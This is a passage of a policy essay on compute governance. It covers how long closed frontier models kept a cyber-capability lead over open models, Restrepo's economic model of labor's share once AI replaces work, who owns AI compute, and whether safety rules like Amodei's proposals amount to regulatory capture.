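The five-month estimate may be too short. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 on par with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The evidence is clearer for Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it performs about as well as June's Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks with stronger defenses.

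Some of the capability may have been available all along. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes tests in which small open models recognized flaws that Anthropic had showcased. But nearly all of them also reported a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system after its developers had fixed it. Someone who used such a model to search a large program would have to sort the real flaws from many false ones.

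### Compute or restraint?

Anthropic created the buffer by keeping the weights private and limiting access. If it had published the weights in April, defenders would have had no head start, even if only a few companies could afford to train such a model. None of the compute thresholds in force required Anthropic to hold the model back.

Compute matters more to how long the buffer lasted, because rivals needed hardware to catch up. In June Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argued that China lacked the most advanced chips and enough data to build a competitive frontier model, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Yet Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, which it had released only in June. Z.ai attributes all the gains to artificial training environments and more reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *China’s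 Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Reinforcement learning can also use a lot of compute, so limited access to chips may still have slowed Z.ai down. But it didn't need to repeat the largest stage of training, which is the easiest to detect under compute rules.

Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This lengthened the delay slightly. Nobody has measured how much of the five to seven months came from scarce chips rather than scarce expertise or secret methods. Compute rules deserve credit for only part of the delay, which depended from the start on one company's restraint.

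Compute reports would also have given little warning. AISI thinks hacking skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. The government could have learned from a register of large training runs that Anthropic was training a big model, but not that the model would be unusually good at breaking into computers. Past trends would not have revealed when such a model would arrive either, since Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of them. Someone had to test the model to find out how well it could hack, and compute reports could only have identified it as worth testing.

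### Turning time into protection

A buffer protects a system only if defenders finish their work before attackers get the capability. For a single software flaw, the condition is

*t*(find) + *t*(fix) + *t*(install) < *B*,

where *B* is the length of the buffer. In May the maintainers of open-source projects needed two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. With a buffer of at least five months, that leaves ample time for any one flaw.

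The trouble is that scanning finds possible flaws faster than people can review them. By October, six months of scanning had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). At that rate, reviewing the other 23,000 would take nearly two more years, even if the scanning stopped. Volunteers maintain much of this open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies that fix their own code were faster, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a tool based on a weaker, publicly available Claude model.

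A finished patch must also reach users, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw is. Firefox sends out updates only weekly. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, built attacks from Firefox's published fixes in less than two days each. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, despite about $100,000 of compute.

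Software makers are adapting to this faster pace. People who found a flaw traditionally gave the software's maker 90 days before publishing the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. A shorter deadline pressures slow companies, but it also exposes users sooner if the patch isn't ready or they haven't installed it. Good basic security would stop most current attacks and doesn't depend on any particular patch.

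It is hard to tell how much harm the head start prevented. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. His evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. But defenders had already had months to prepare by then, so a calm September is weak evidence of what an April leak would have done. Then so many critical flaws came to light in late October that people in the industry called it "Black October". Lambert still largely held to his claim but admitted to being nervous.

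### Defenses outside AI

Biological threats are much harder to prepare for in a few months. The first Covid-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed, and they still took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval. A buffer of five to seven months would have run out before then, and producing enough vaccine for most of the world took even longer.

Defenders therefore need to begin before the danger is certain. Toner offers a non-expert's sketch of what governments could do. They could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and invest in drugs and vaccines that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine. They could also build factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. These measures would also help against natural outbreaks, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came.

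DNA synthesis screening works whether an attacker got the recipe from a closed model, an open one or a textbook, because the attacker still needs the DNA. Laboratories often order custom DNA from specialized companies. Under screening rules, those companies compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. They can see what they are about to make, whereas a cloud provider may see only chip-hours and power use. Screening fails if the attacker finds a supplier that doesn't screen or can make the DNA without a supplier, so it needs wide adoption to work well.

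The biological buffer may already be running out. Toner thought it had begun by early 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. AISI warns against applying its hacking measurements to other fields, so the lag before open models catch up may differ in biology. If it is nearly as short, though, the time to prepare since early 2025 has been far too short for most vaccine programs.

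### Who gets the tools in the meantime?

Delay also harms defenders, who get advanced tools later. Baptista and Chen reported that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not just a few users of closed models. Lambert similarly sees open models as balancing attackers and defenders. Anthropic itself estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. In June about 200 organizations had Mythos Preview, at most one in a thousand of that number.

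Restricted access also rewards secrecy. A company that withholds a powerful model decides which defenders get it, and outsiders can't easily test its claims about how dangerous the model is. The company also builds up a private list of unfixed flaws in other people's software. VulnCheck calculated that Anthropic had reported fewer than 10 percent of its findings to software maintainers, and found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. A thief who obtained the unreported findings would learn of flaws that almost nobody else knew about.

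The best reply is that open-source developers don't need the weights to benefit from the model. Anthropic now offers their projects free, regular scans by its strongest models, and since October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Publishing the weights would have helped people find more flaws, but by May there were too few people to check and fix the ones already found. It would also have given the model to attackers, who need only one unfixed flaw.

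This reply justifies a short delay better than a long one. The benefit of withholding a model falls as defenders finish the urgent work, but the delay continues to disadvantage everyone without access. The benefit fell sharply after August because attackers could download GLM-5.3, while small security teams still had to apply to Anthropic for its least restricted models.

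## Why would owning compute bring power once AI replaces labor?

Under the insurance claim, compute governance limits misuse and keeps power from concentrating. Whether it can keep power from concentrating depends on how compute brings power. One economic explanation is that if AI can do nearly every job, most income goes to whoever owns the computers, and everyone else loses the bargaining power that comes from being needed. This can happen without a coup or a disobedient AI. Easy alignment would probably speed it up, because employers could rely on machines to obey.

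### Work that growth depends on

The most explicit version of the argument is a mathematical model in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025). Restrepo assumes that the world's stock of compute keeps growing without limit and that researchers develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. AGI makes it possible to automate any job, but a particular job may not be worth automating if the compute could do something more useful.

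Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work* has to grow for the economy to keep growing, or else it becomes infinitely valuable. Possible examples are producing food and energy, scientific research, logistics, national defense and policing. *Supplementary work* can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows, without its price soaring. Restrepo suggests crafts, literature, hospitality and the work of judges. Which work belongs to which kind will depend on what people in the future want.

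In the model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

If people specialized in a few essential jobs and left the others to AI, it would eventually pay to use AI for the essential jobs too. This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, by which two countries gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose AI runs the power plants and people make all the deliveries. Adding compute keeps increasing the supply of electricity, but the number of drivers stays the same. Deliveries slow the whole economy and become more and more expensive, until it pays to use some of the compute for deliveries. The same happens with any other bottleneck that people try to keep for themselves.

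### What a worker is worth in compute

When a person does a job that AI could do, the compute AI would have needed is free for other uses. In a competitive market, the wage settles at the value of that compute. People who can do several kinds of work earn the most in the kind that would take AI the most compute.

In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*).

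*Q* is the stock of compute, *H* is the total skill of all workers measured in units of compute, and *A* is the output that one unit of compute produces. Before AGI, compute and labor make each other more productive, so better computers tend to raise wages. In this equation the two are added together, so another data center adds only its own output and leaves wages unchanged.

Supplementary work that people still do adds another term to the equation, but its wages are lower than the cost of the compute that could replace it, because employers would otherwise automate the work.

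Current chip rental prices give a rough sense of that ceiling on wages. Ten H100s perform about 10^16 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which is one estimate of what a human brain does. At $2 per chip per hour, they cost $20 an hour, so an employer whose software could do a person's job on those chips would pay the person no more than $20 an hour. If the job took 10^15 operations a second, the ceiling would be $2 an hour, and if it took 10^18, about $2,000. The ceiling rises when compute is scarce, because rental prices go up. By May 2026, the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30 percent that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

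Total wages in the simple case are *A* × *H*. Dividing them by output gives labor's share of income:

*AH* / *A*(*Q* + *H*) = *H* / (*Q* + *H*).

When supplementary work is included, this fraction is an upper limit on the share. It approaches zero as *Q* grows, although wages do not fall. The table shows this for *H* = 100 and *A* = 1.

| Compute (*Q*) | Total output | Total wages | Labor's share |
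|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50 percent |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 percent |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 percent |

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI. In the proof, a group of workers moves to a zone without AI and produces things the old way. If they produced more there than they currently earn, moving them would raise total output. That is impossible if the economy already uses everyone efficiently, so their current wages must be at least as high as what they would produce in the zone. In an extension of the model where AI also does scientific research, technology makes both people and compute more productive, so wages can keep rising while labor's share of income falls to zero.

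In *Discussion*, their response to the chapter, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident. They point out that real workers start from today's partly automated economy, not one without automation. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over the tasks that demanded the most expertise. The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, but a zone without AI would have to outbid data centers for land and electricity. Restrepo accepts this and argues that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce inputs would still rise, though that would not help people who have only their wages.

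### When would compute outweigh people?

The limit on labor's share reaches one half when the stock of compute equals human compute. Labor receives roughly half of world income today, so the limit would start to matter at about that point.

If the stock starts at *Q*₀ and grows by a factor of *g* every year, it equals human compute after

*t* = ln(*H*/*Q*₀) / ln(*g*) years.

If 8 billion people each perform 10^16 operations a second, *H* is 8 × 10^25. Restrepo puts the present stock of compute at 10^21 operations a second, or 1/80,000 of *H*. If the stock triples every year, it will equal *H*, and the limit will reach one half, after ln(80,000)/ln(3), or about 10.3 years.

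That starting point is out of date because it comes from an estimate for early 2023. According to Epoch AI, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, and the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI counts an H100 as 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the total is 4 × 10^22 operations a second, or 40 times Restrepo's figure. With these numbers, the limit reaches one half after 6.4 years, in 2032.

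Estimates of the brain's computing power vary much more than estimates of the chip stock. Restrepo gives a range of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second in one passage and lowers the bottom of the range to 10^15 in another.

| Operations per second per person | Human compute (*H*) | Years until *Q* = *H*, Restrepo's stock, tripling yearly | Years from the end of 2025, Epoch's stock and growth |
|---|---|---|---|
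| 10^15 | 8 × 10^24 | 8.2 | 4.4 (2030) |
| 10^16 | 8 × 10^25 | 10.3 | 6.4 (2032) |
| 10^17 | 8 × 10^26 | 12.4 | 8.3 (2034) |
| 10^18 | 8 × 10^27 | 14.5 | 10.2 (2036) |

If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a thousandfold difference between estimates of the brain's computing power moves the date when compute catches up by less than six years. After that date, the upper limit on labor's share falls from 50 percent to 10 percent in under two years and to 1 percent in under four.

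The calculation overstates human compute because it counts all 8 billion people, including children and pensioners, as if they worked day and night like chips. Counting only about 3.6 billion workers at 40 hours a week would cut human compute roughly ninefold and bring the date forward by almost two years. The calculation also uses the brain's compute as a stand-in for what AI needs to do the same job, which could be far more or far less. As better algorithms reduce that amount, labor's share falls even if nobody builds another data center.

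These dates show when there would be enough hardware for AI to replace workers, assuming the software exists. They don't forecast when AI will replace them. Until that software exists, people in bottleneck jobs that AI cannot do may earn much more than the ceiling.

The stock of compute may also grow more slowly. Thompson and colleagues note that the yearly improvement in ordinary processors' performance per dollar fell from 48 percent around 2000 to 8 percent by 2013, and that AI chips face the same physical limits. If the stock only doubled every year, the 6.4 years would become 11. They also cite an estimate that, for many jobs computer vision can already do, such as visual inspection, employing people would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

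Another of their reasons for expecting a slow transition is now much weaker. They cited the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 as an example of a task where large increases in spending had improved AI performance only slightly. In August 2025, the best AI scored 16 percent, while people scored about 60. AI scores have since risen far above 16 percent.

### From income to power

People can lose their income without losing power. Pensioners earn no wages, but politicians still court their votes. The political argument is about why governments and employers have to take ordinary people into account at all.

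If every worker in the world went on strike today, almost everything would stop within days, because machines need people to run them. In the economy described by Restrepo's equation, the same strike would reduce output from *A*(*Q* + *H*) to *AQ*, a loss exactly equal to labor's share. If that share were 1 percent, the economy would lose 1 percent of its output and the owners of compute would lose nothing.

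Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made the political case in a 2025 series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse*. The name comes from the "resource curse", the theory that governments with plenty of oil money neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax them. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to pay for schools, hospitals and courts, since healthy and educated people earn more. The United States raises more than four fifths of its federal revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, which fall mainly on wages. Drago and Laine expect AGI to weaken governments' reason to invest in their citizens everywhere, along with employers' reasons to train and promote people. Companies would replace junior staff first, then increasingly senior staff.

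Rulers also need people to enforce their orders. Many governments have fallen when soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. Restrepo's list of likely bottlenecks includes policing and national defense, so in the model AI eventually does that work too, even if no one's goal is a more obedient army.

The evidence from oil states is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic than similar countries. But in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it struck oil, and still is. So democratic institutions can survive when a government depends less on taxing wages. But even the richest oil states have needed human soldiers,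 officials and engineers, so their history is only partly reassuring about a government that could replace all of them with AI.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. As AI takes over work, decisions and the writing of books and news, that dependence disappears, and voting and consumer choice may be too weak to protect those interests on their own. Problems in one area spread to the others, as when companies that no longer need workers spend their profits on lobbying. This can happen even if each AI system does what its user asks, so aligning individual systems does not prevent it.

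Drago and Laine mostly fear that a few people will hold power over the rest. Kulveit and colleagues think those few might lose power too, because an executive or general who insists on making every decision personally will fall behind a rival who lets AI decide. If they are right, owning compute could bring great power only temporarily.

In their 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel examine how such an advantage grows over generations. The economist Thomas Piketty had argued that wealth tends to concentrate without end unless governments redistribute it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because as people accumulated machines, they needed more workers to use them, so wages rose and the return on another machine fell. AI and robots could keep returns from falling by doing the workers' part too. Returns don't fall in Restrepo's model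 either, since one more unit of compute always adds *A*, however much there already is. Small differences in saving then add up. If one fortune grows by 10 percent a year and another by 5, the ratio between them doubles about every 15 years.

### Who holds the compute now?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI estimated these shares from company accounts and analysts' reports, and its *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that rents them out. Outside investors own part of some data centers, and other data centers serve as security for loans.

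The companies that build the leading models are a partly different group. The table gives estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimates count all the compute a developer used for research, training and inference.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used (median) | 90 percent range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
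| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI itself |

No single company is close to controlling the world's compute. The medians for these five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimated in May that roughly 16 million were in operation. The five therefore used less than two fifths of the total, and the largest used about 11 percent. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, open models, and the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media.

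OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so the power could lie with them or with the companies that own it. In Restrepo's model it lies with the owners, because AGI is knowledge that anyone can use, so nobody can charge extra for it and all the income goes to compute and workers. In reality, a company with a much better model than its rivals could keep part of the income. That advantage shrinks if rivals catch up quickly, and open models have recently been only months behind. Publishing weights, which spreads access to AI, may therefore also shift income from AI developers to the owners of data centers.

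Companies that rent compute have some protection. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from several suppliers, and the suppliers need customers. Even SpaceXAI, a competitor, has agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data center and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. But a company that depends on its rivals' data centers is in a weaker position than its fame suggests.

AI companies that rent compute are gaining a larger share of the world's total. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world total tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 percent of the world's compute and kept growing at that relative speed, they would hold about 80 percent within five years. Epoch calls this example naive and doubts that growth can continue at this pace unless AI transforms the economy. Spending on AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion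 a year, almost 1 percent of world output.

### Shares and taxes

Companies belong to their shareholders, so income from compute need not go to only a few people. Pension funds hold large stakes in all five of the biggest owners, and a person with a retirement account probably has a small claim on the income from Google's chips. Lenders also have claims on the companies' income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the five companies' investment spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026, which leaves them more dependent on outside money.

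This spreads the income less widely than it might seem. The richest tenth of American households own almost nine tenths of the stock that households hold, and most people in the world own none. Control is even more concentrated. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders together have a majority at its parent company, Alphabet, because their shares carry extra votes. A pension saver might grow rich in Restrepo's economy and still have no say in how the data centers are used.

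Taxes could pass some of the income from compute to people who own no shares. Restrepo suggests using them to pay everyone a basic income, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. In the last row of the first table, compute earns 9,900 and workers earn 100, so a 10 percent tax on compute income would raise 990, almost ten times total wages. Data centers are also hard to hide from a tax inspector, for the same reasons that make compute easy to regulate.

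Collecting the money may be harder. Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital. They think it would have to be international, since owners could otherwise build in whichever country taxes them least. Countries without data centers would still have little to tax. In a 2025 dataset of leading AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power and China 15 percent. A government in Nigeria or Bangladesh could lose its wage tax revenue and get nothing to replace it, unless Americans chose to share.

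Taxation also depends on the political power that people are supposed to be losing. Thompson and colleagues warn that inequality could give the shareholders of AGI companies "overwhelming political power", and that wages might then fall even below their level in Restrepo's competitive market. A worker can threaten to quit, while someone living on a government payment can only vote, protest or go to court. Those rights would protect people well if they were secure before labor lost its value, as Norway's were before oil, but they would be much harder to win afterwards.

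Taxation therefore addresses the worry about poverty better than the worry about power. It would also make the government much stronger, because most people's income would pass through it.

### Energy, robots and the human touch

Compute might not be the scarcest input. Thompson and colleagues object that materials, space and energy could limit growth even after AI has replaced labor. If they did, some of the income would go to whoever owns mines, land and power plants. Restrepo partly allows for this by treating *Q*, where necessary, as a bundle of chips, energy and machines. "Compute" may then be owned by many different companies and governments, each holding part of the bundle.

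Energy looks like a serious constraint on the dates in the second table. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts to run about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Matching 8 billion people at 10^16 operations a second each takes about 40 billion H100s, which would need 44 terawatts at that rate. The world generates an average of about 3.5 terawatts of electricity. Chips are becoming more efficient, though. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months and its power capacity every ten, which implies about 1.4 times as much computing per watt each year. At that pace, the requirement would fall to roughly 4.5 terawatts by 2032, still more than the world generates now.

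If a person's work takes 10^16 operations a second, electricity supply will probably delay the crossover well past 2032. If it takes 10^15, the chips would need about 0.9 terawatts in 2030, a quarter of the world's current electricity generation, which is still an enormous amount to build in four years.

A lack of capable robots could be another bottleneck. AI may learn to do most office work long before machines can repair a roof or lift a patient out of bed. Electricians and nurses would then hold essential jobs in a rapidly growing economy, and their wages could rise steeply. They could also disrupt the economy by going on strike. They would keep this leverage only until someone built good enough robots, which AI would presumably help design.

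People may also keep wanting some things from other people. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom people watch for their struggle and achievement. As people grow richer, they spend more of their income on services such as health care, education and entertainment. If they insisted on human providers, labor's share might never reach zero. Restrepo anticipates this objection, arguing that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch and asking whether parents would refuse their sick child a superhuman doctor.

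Even if the discussants are right about athletes, this kind of work brings income without much leverage. A government can survive a strike by football players, but it has more to fear from one by soldiers, power-plant engineers or its data center technicians. It has a strong reason to listen to these workers until it has machines that can do their jobs.

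## Does compute policy spread private power or protect the largest companies?

If income and bargaining power pass to whoever controls compute, a handful of cloud companies and AI developers already have a large advantage. Compute policy could reduce that advantage by helping others get hardware, or increase it through rules that restrain potential competitors along with dangerous developers.

### How safety rules can shelter incumbents

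Compliance costs burden small companies most when smaller projects don't have lower compliance costs. By the earlier estimate, renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, and a run of 10^27 FLOP costs 100 times as much. If audits, lawyers and security staff cost each developer $5 million, that would add more than a third to the cost of the smaller run and 0.4 percent to the cost of the larger one.

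A license can be a higher barrier than cost for newcomers, who can borrow money but have no track record. If regulators require applicants to show experience in testing dangerous models, only companies that already build them will qualify.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made the broadest version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a proposal to license the most advanced models. Howard argues that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A rule that demands this guarantee would, in his view, end up restricting who may have the model. A few companies and governments would keep full access, including the ability to retrain it, while everyone else would get a limited product. Howard thinks this gap in access would attract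 the people who most want power and reverse the spread of knowledge that began with the Enlightenment. He would regulate harmful uses and leave development open.

Easy alignment strengthens Howard's argument, since an obedient model is worth more to whoever has full access to it. But open weights don't give everyone equal power, because running a model at large scale still takes a data center.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to nonproliferation, their term for policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licensing or bans on open weights. Like Toner, they expect enforcement to become more intrusive as training gets cheaper. They also think these policies would be dangerous if they worked. If hospitals, banks and utilities all depend on two or three models, one flaw can affect them all, and fewer outside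 researchers can find it. This objection is strong against permanent restrictions, weaker against a delay of some months, and very weak against a duty to report a training run.

Customer checks raise a different problem because Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to AI developers and also sell their own models. A check gives them a legal reason to ask a competitor what it is training and on how many chips, and sometimes to suspend its account. A review that delayed a training run by a month would hurt a developer whose lead over open models is only four to seven months.

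In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) calls such decisions "private governance", meaning that a company's contracts and technical choices work like public rules, but the people affected can't negotiate them. He thinks the risk is greatest when a service is important and hard to replace, the provider decides in secret, and nobody can effectively review the decision. A customer that has built its data, software and staff skills around one cloud can't easily leave. Competing models may also run on the same provider's machines, so a market can look more varied than it is.

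### Do exemptions solve the problem?

Supporters of compute thresholds reply that high thresholds exempt small companies. In comments on a California policy report, the legal research group LawAI compared thresholds to speed limits, saying that both are somewhat arbitrary but help keep a rule narrow. The revenue tests in California and New York exempt more companies from the more extensive requirements.

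Reporting alone would probably cost companies little. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and owners of very large clusters. It expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies and take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. That is about 330 hours per company, or $67,000 at $200 an hour. The department never finished the rule, and its estimate covers only paperwork. Outside audits, or security good enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service, would cost far more.

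A revenue test deals well with fixed compliance costs, since a company that earns $500 million a year can spend $5 million, or 1 percent of its revenue, on them. The test helps less with licenses or limits on open weights. A company large enough to challenge the leaders would no longer be exempt, and money doesn't help a developer that isn't allowed to publish its model.

### The dispute between Amodei and Sacks

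On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block training or releases.

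David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote. He also said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

Sacks also objected to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put leading models at about 10^27, which is about 100 times the threshold. In October he had warned that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

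Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier, and a run that costs $14 million is within reach of a well-funded start-up. But the framework in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, adds a second test and covers only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. That test would exempt a start-up with one large model. It would also exempt most businesses that customize an open model, even if the law counted the compute used to train the original model.

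Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime. Under product liability, a company pays after its product causes harm, so a newcomer faces no fixed cost before it can start. But a start-up would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims of a catastrophe, so it has too little reason to prevent one. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability.

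Sacks had already accused Amodei in August of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licenses. In *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, Kahn (2026) replied that licensing does not necessarily lead to regulatory capture and that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

### How to recognize capture

Amodei and Sacks each have a financial interest in their own position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. Sacks co-founded a firm that invests in start-ups. Either man could still be right, and the text of a proposed law is better evidence of whom it would benefit than their motives are.

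Regulatory capture can involve raising rivals' costs, as Sacks alleges. A law would suggest this if it covered companies too small to build dangerous models or automatically licensed existing companies. The size test in Anthropic's June framework is evidence against the charge, as long as it stays in the final text and legislators keep it up to date.

The waiting period would also put Anthropic at a disadvantage. If all the leading American companies wait, their order may not change, but developers not covered by the law would gain two or three months on them with each new model. Open models follow so closely that this is a large part of the lead. However, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips for China. Those bills would hold back some of the rivals that the waiting period would help.

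A company can also capture regulation by writing lenient rules for itself and getting them to replace stricter ones. The evidence for this is stronger, though it comes from October rather than from the November essay. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a leaked bill, published by Politico, that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. AI companies could have paid their own evaluators, who would not have needed a license. The Commerce Department could have blocked a model only by persuading a federal court that a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent.

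Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The June framework had been stricter on this point, calling for evaluators with no financial ties to the company and a system for assigning them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws. In November Amodei wrote that any federal law should mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not shield companies from lawsuits. If he had mainly wanted rules that protected Anthropic, he would have had good reason to seek both limits on state laws and a shield from lawsuits.

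The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposals specified how federal law would displace state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure risk, set thresholds or appoint assessors. If Congress displaced state law first and left the rest for later, the company would face less regulation than before.

The charge of regulatory capture, that compute policy protects the largest companies, is harder to answer if alignment is easy. The speed limit is mainly a defense against AI that improves itself beyond human control, so there would be much less need for it. Testing whether AI systems can help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks would still have a clear public purpose.

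### Public computers

Governments can also spread power by supplying compute themselves. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation has run as a pilot since January 2024, gives researchers time on public supercomputers and on machines that companies contribute. In Europe, "AI factories" built around public supercomputers serve start-ups as well as universities. California's SB 53 sets up a group to design a public cloud called CalCompute but doesn't create the cloud itself, and even the design work depends on funding from the legislature.

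| Fleet | H100-equivalents | How many times larger is OpenAI's? |
|---|---|---|
| CalCompute | None, still a plan | – |
| NAIRR pilot at its launch | About 3,800 | 460 |
| JUPITER, the German machine behind one AI factory | About 24,000 | 73 |
| One planned European "gigafactory" | 100,000 to 250,000 | 7 to 17 |
| OpenAI, all compute used, December 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1 |
| Google, all compute owned, December 2025 | About 5 million | 0.35 |

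The NAIRR figure is converted from the pilot's initial capacity of about 3.8 × 10^18 operations a second. The gigafactory's range depends on whether its 100,000 chips match the H100 or a newer generation about 2.5 times as fast. The European Commission has proposed up to five gigafactories. Even with the faster chips, all five together would have less compute than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

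Public machines are still large enough for some important jobs. If JUPITER did nothing else, it could repeat the estimated training run of Kimi K2.5 in about a week. A university needs only a few dozen chips to run a large open model and test its developer's claims. Marciniak argues that researchers should be able to do this without depending on the companies they are evaluating, and warns that free cloud credits can steer them toward topics that suit the provider. Public compute at this scale can support independent scrutiny, but it can't serve hundreds of millions of users or take much income from the largest owners.

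### Competition law and equal service

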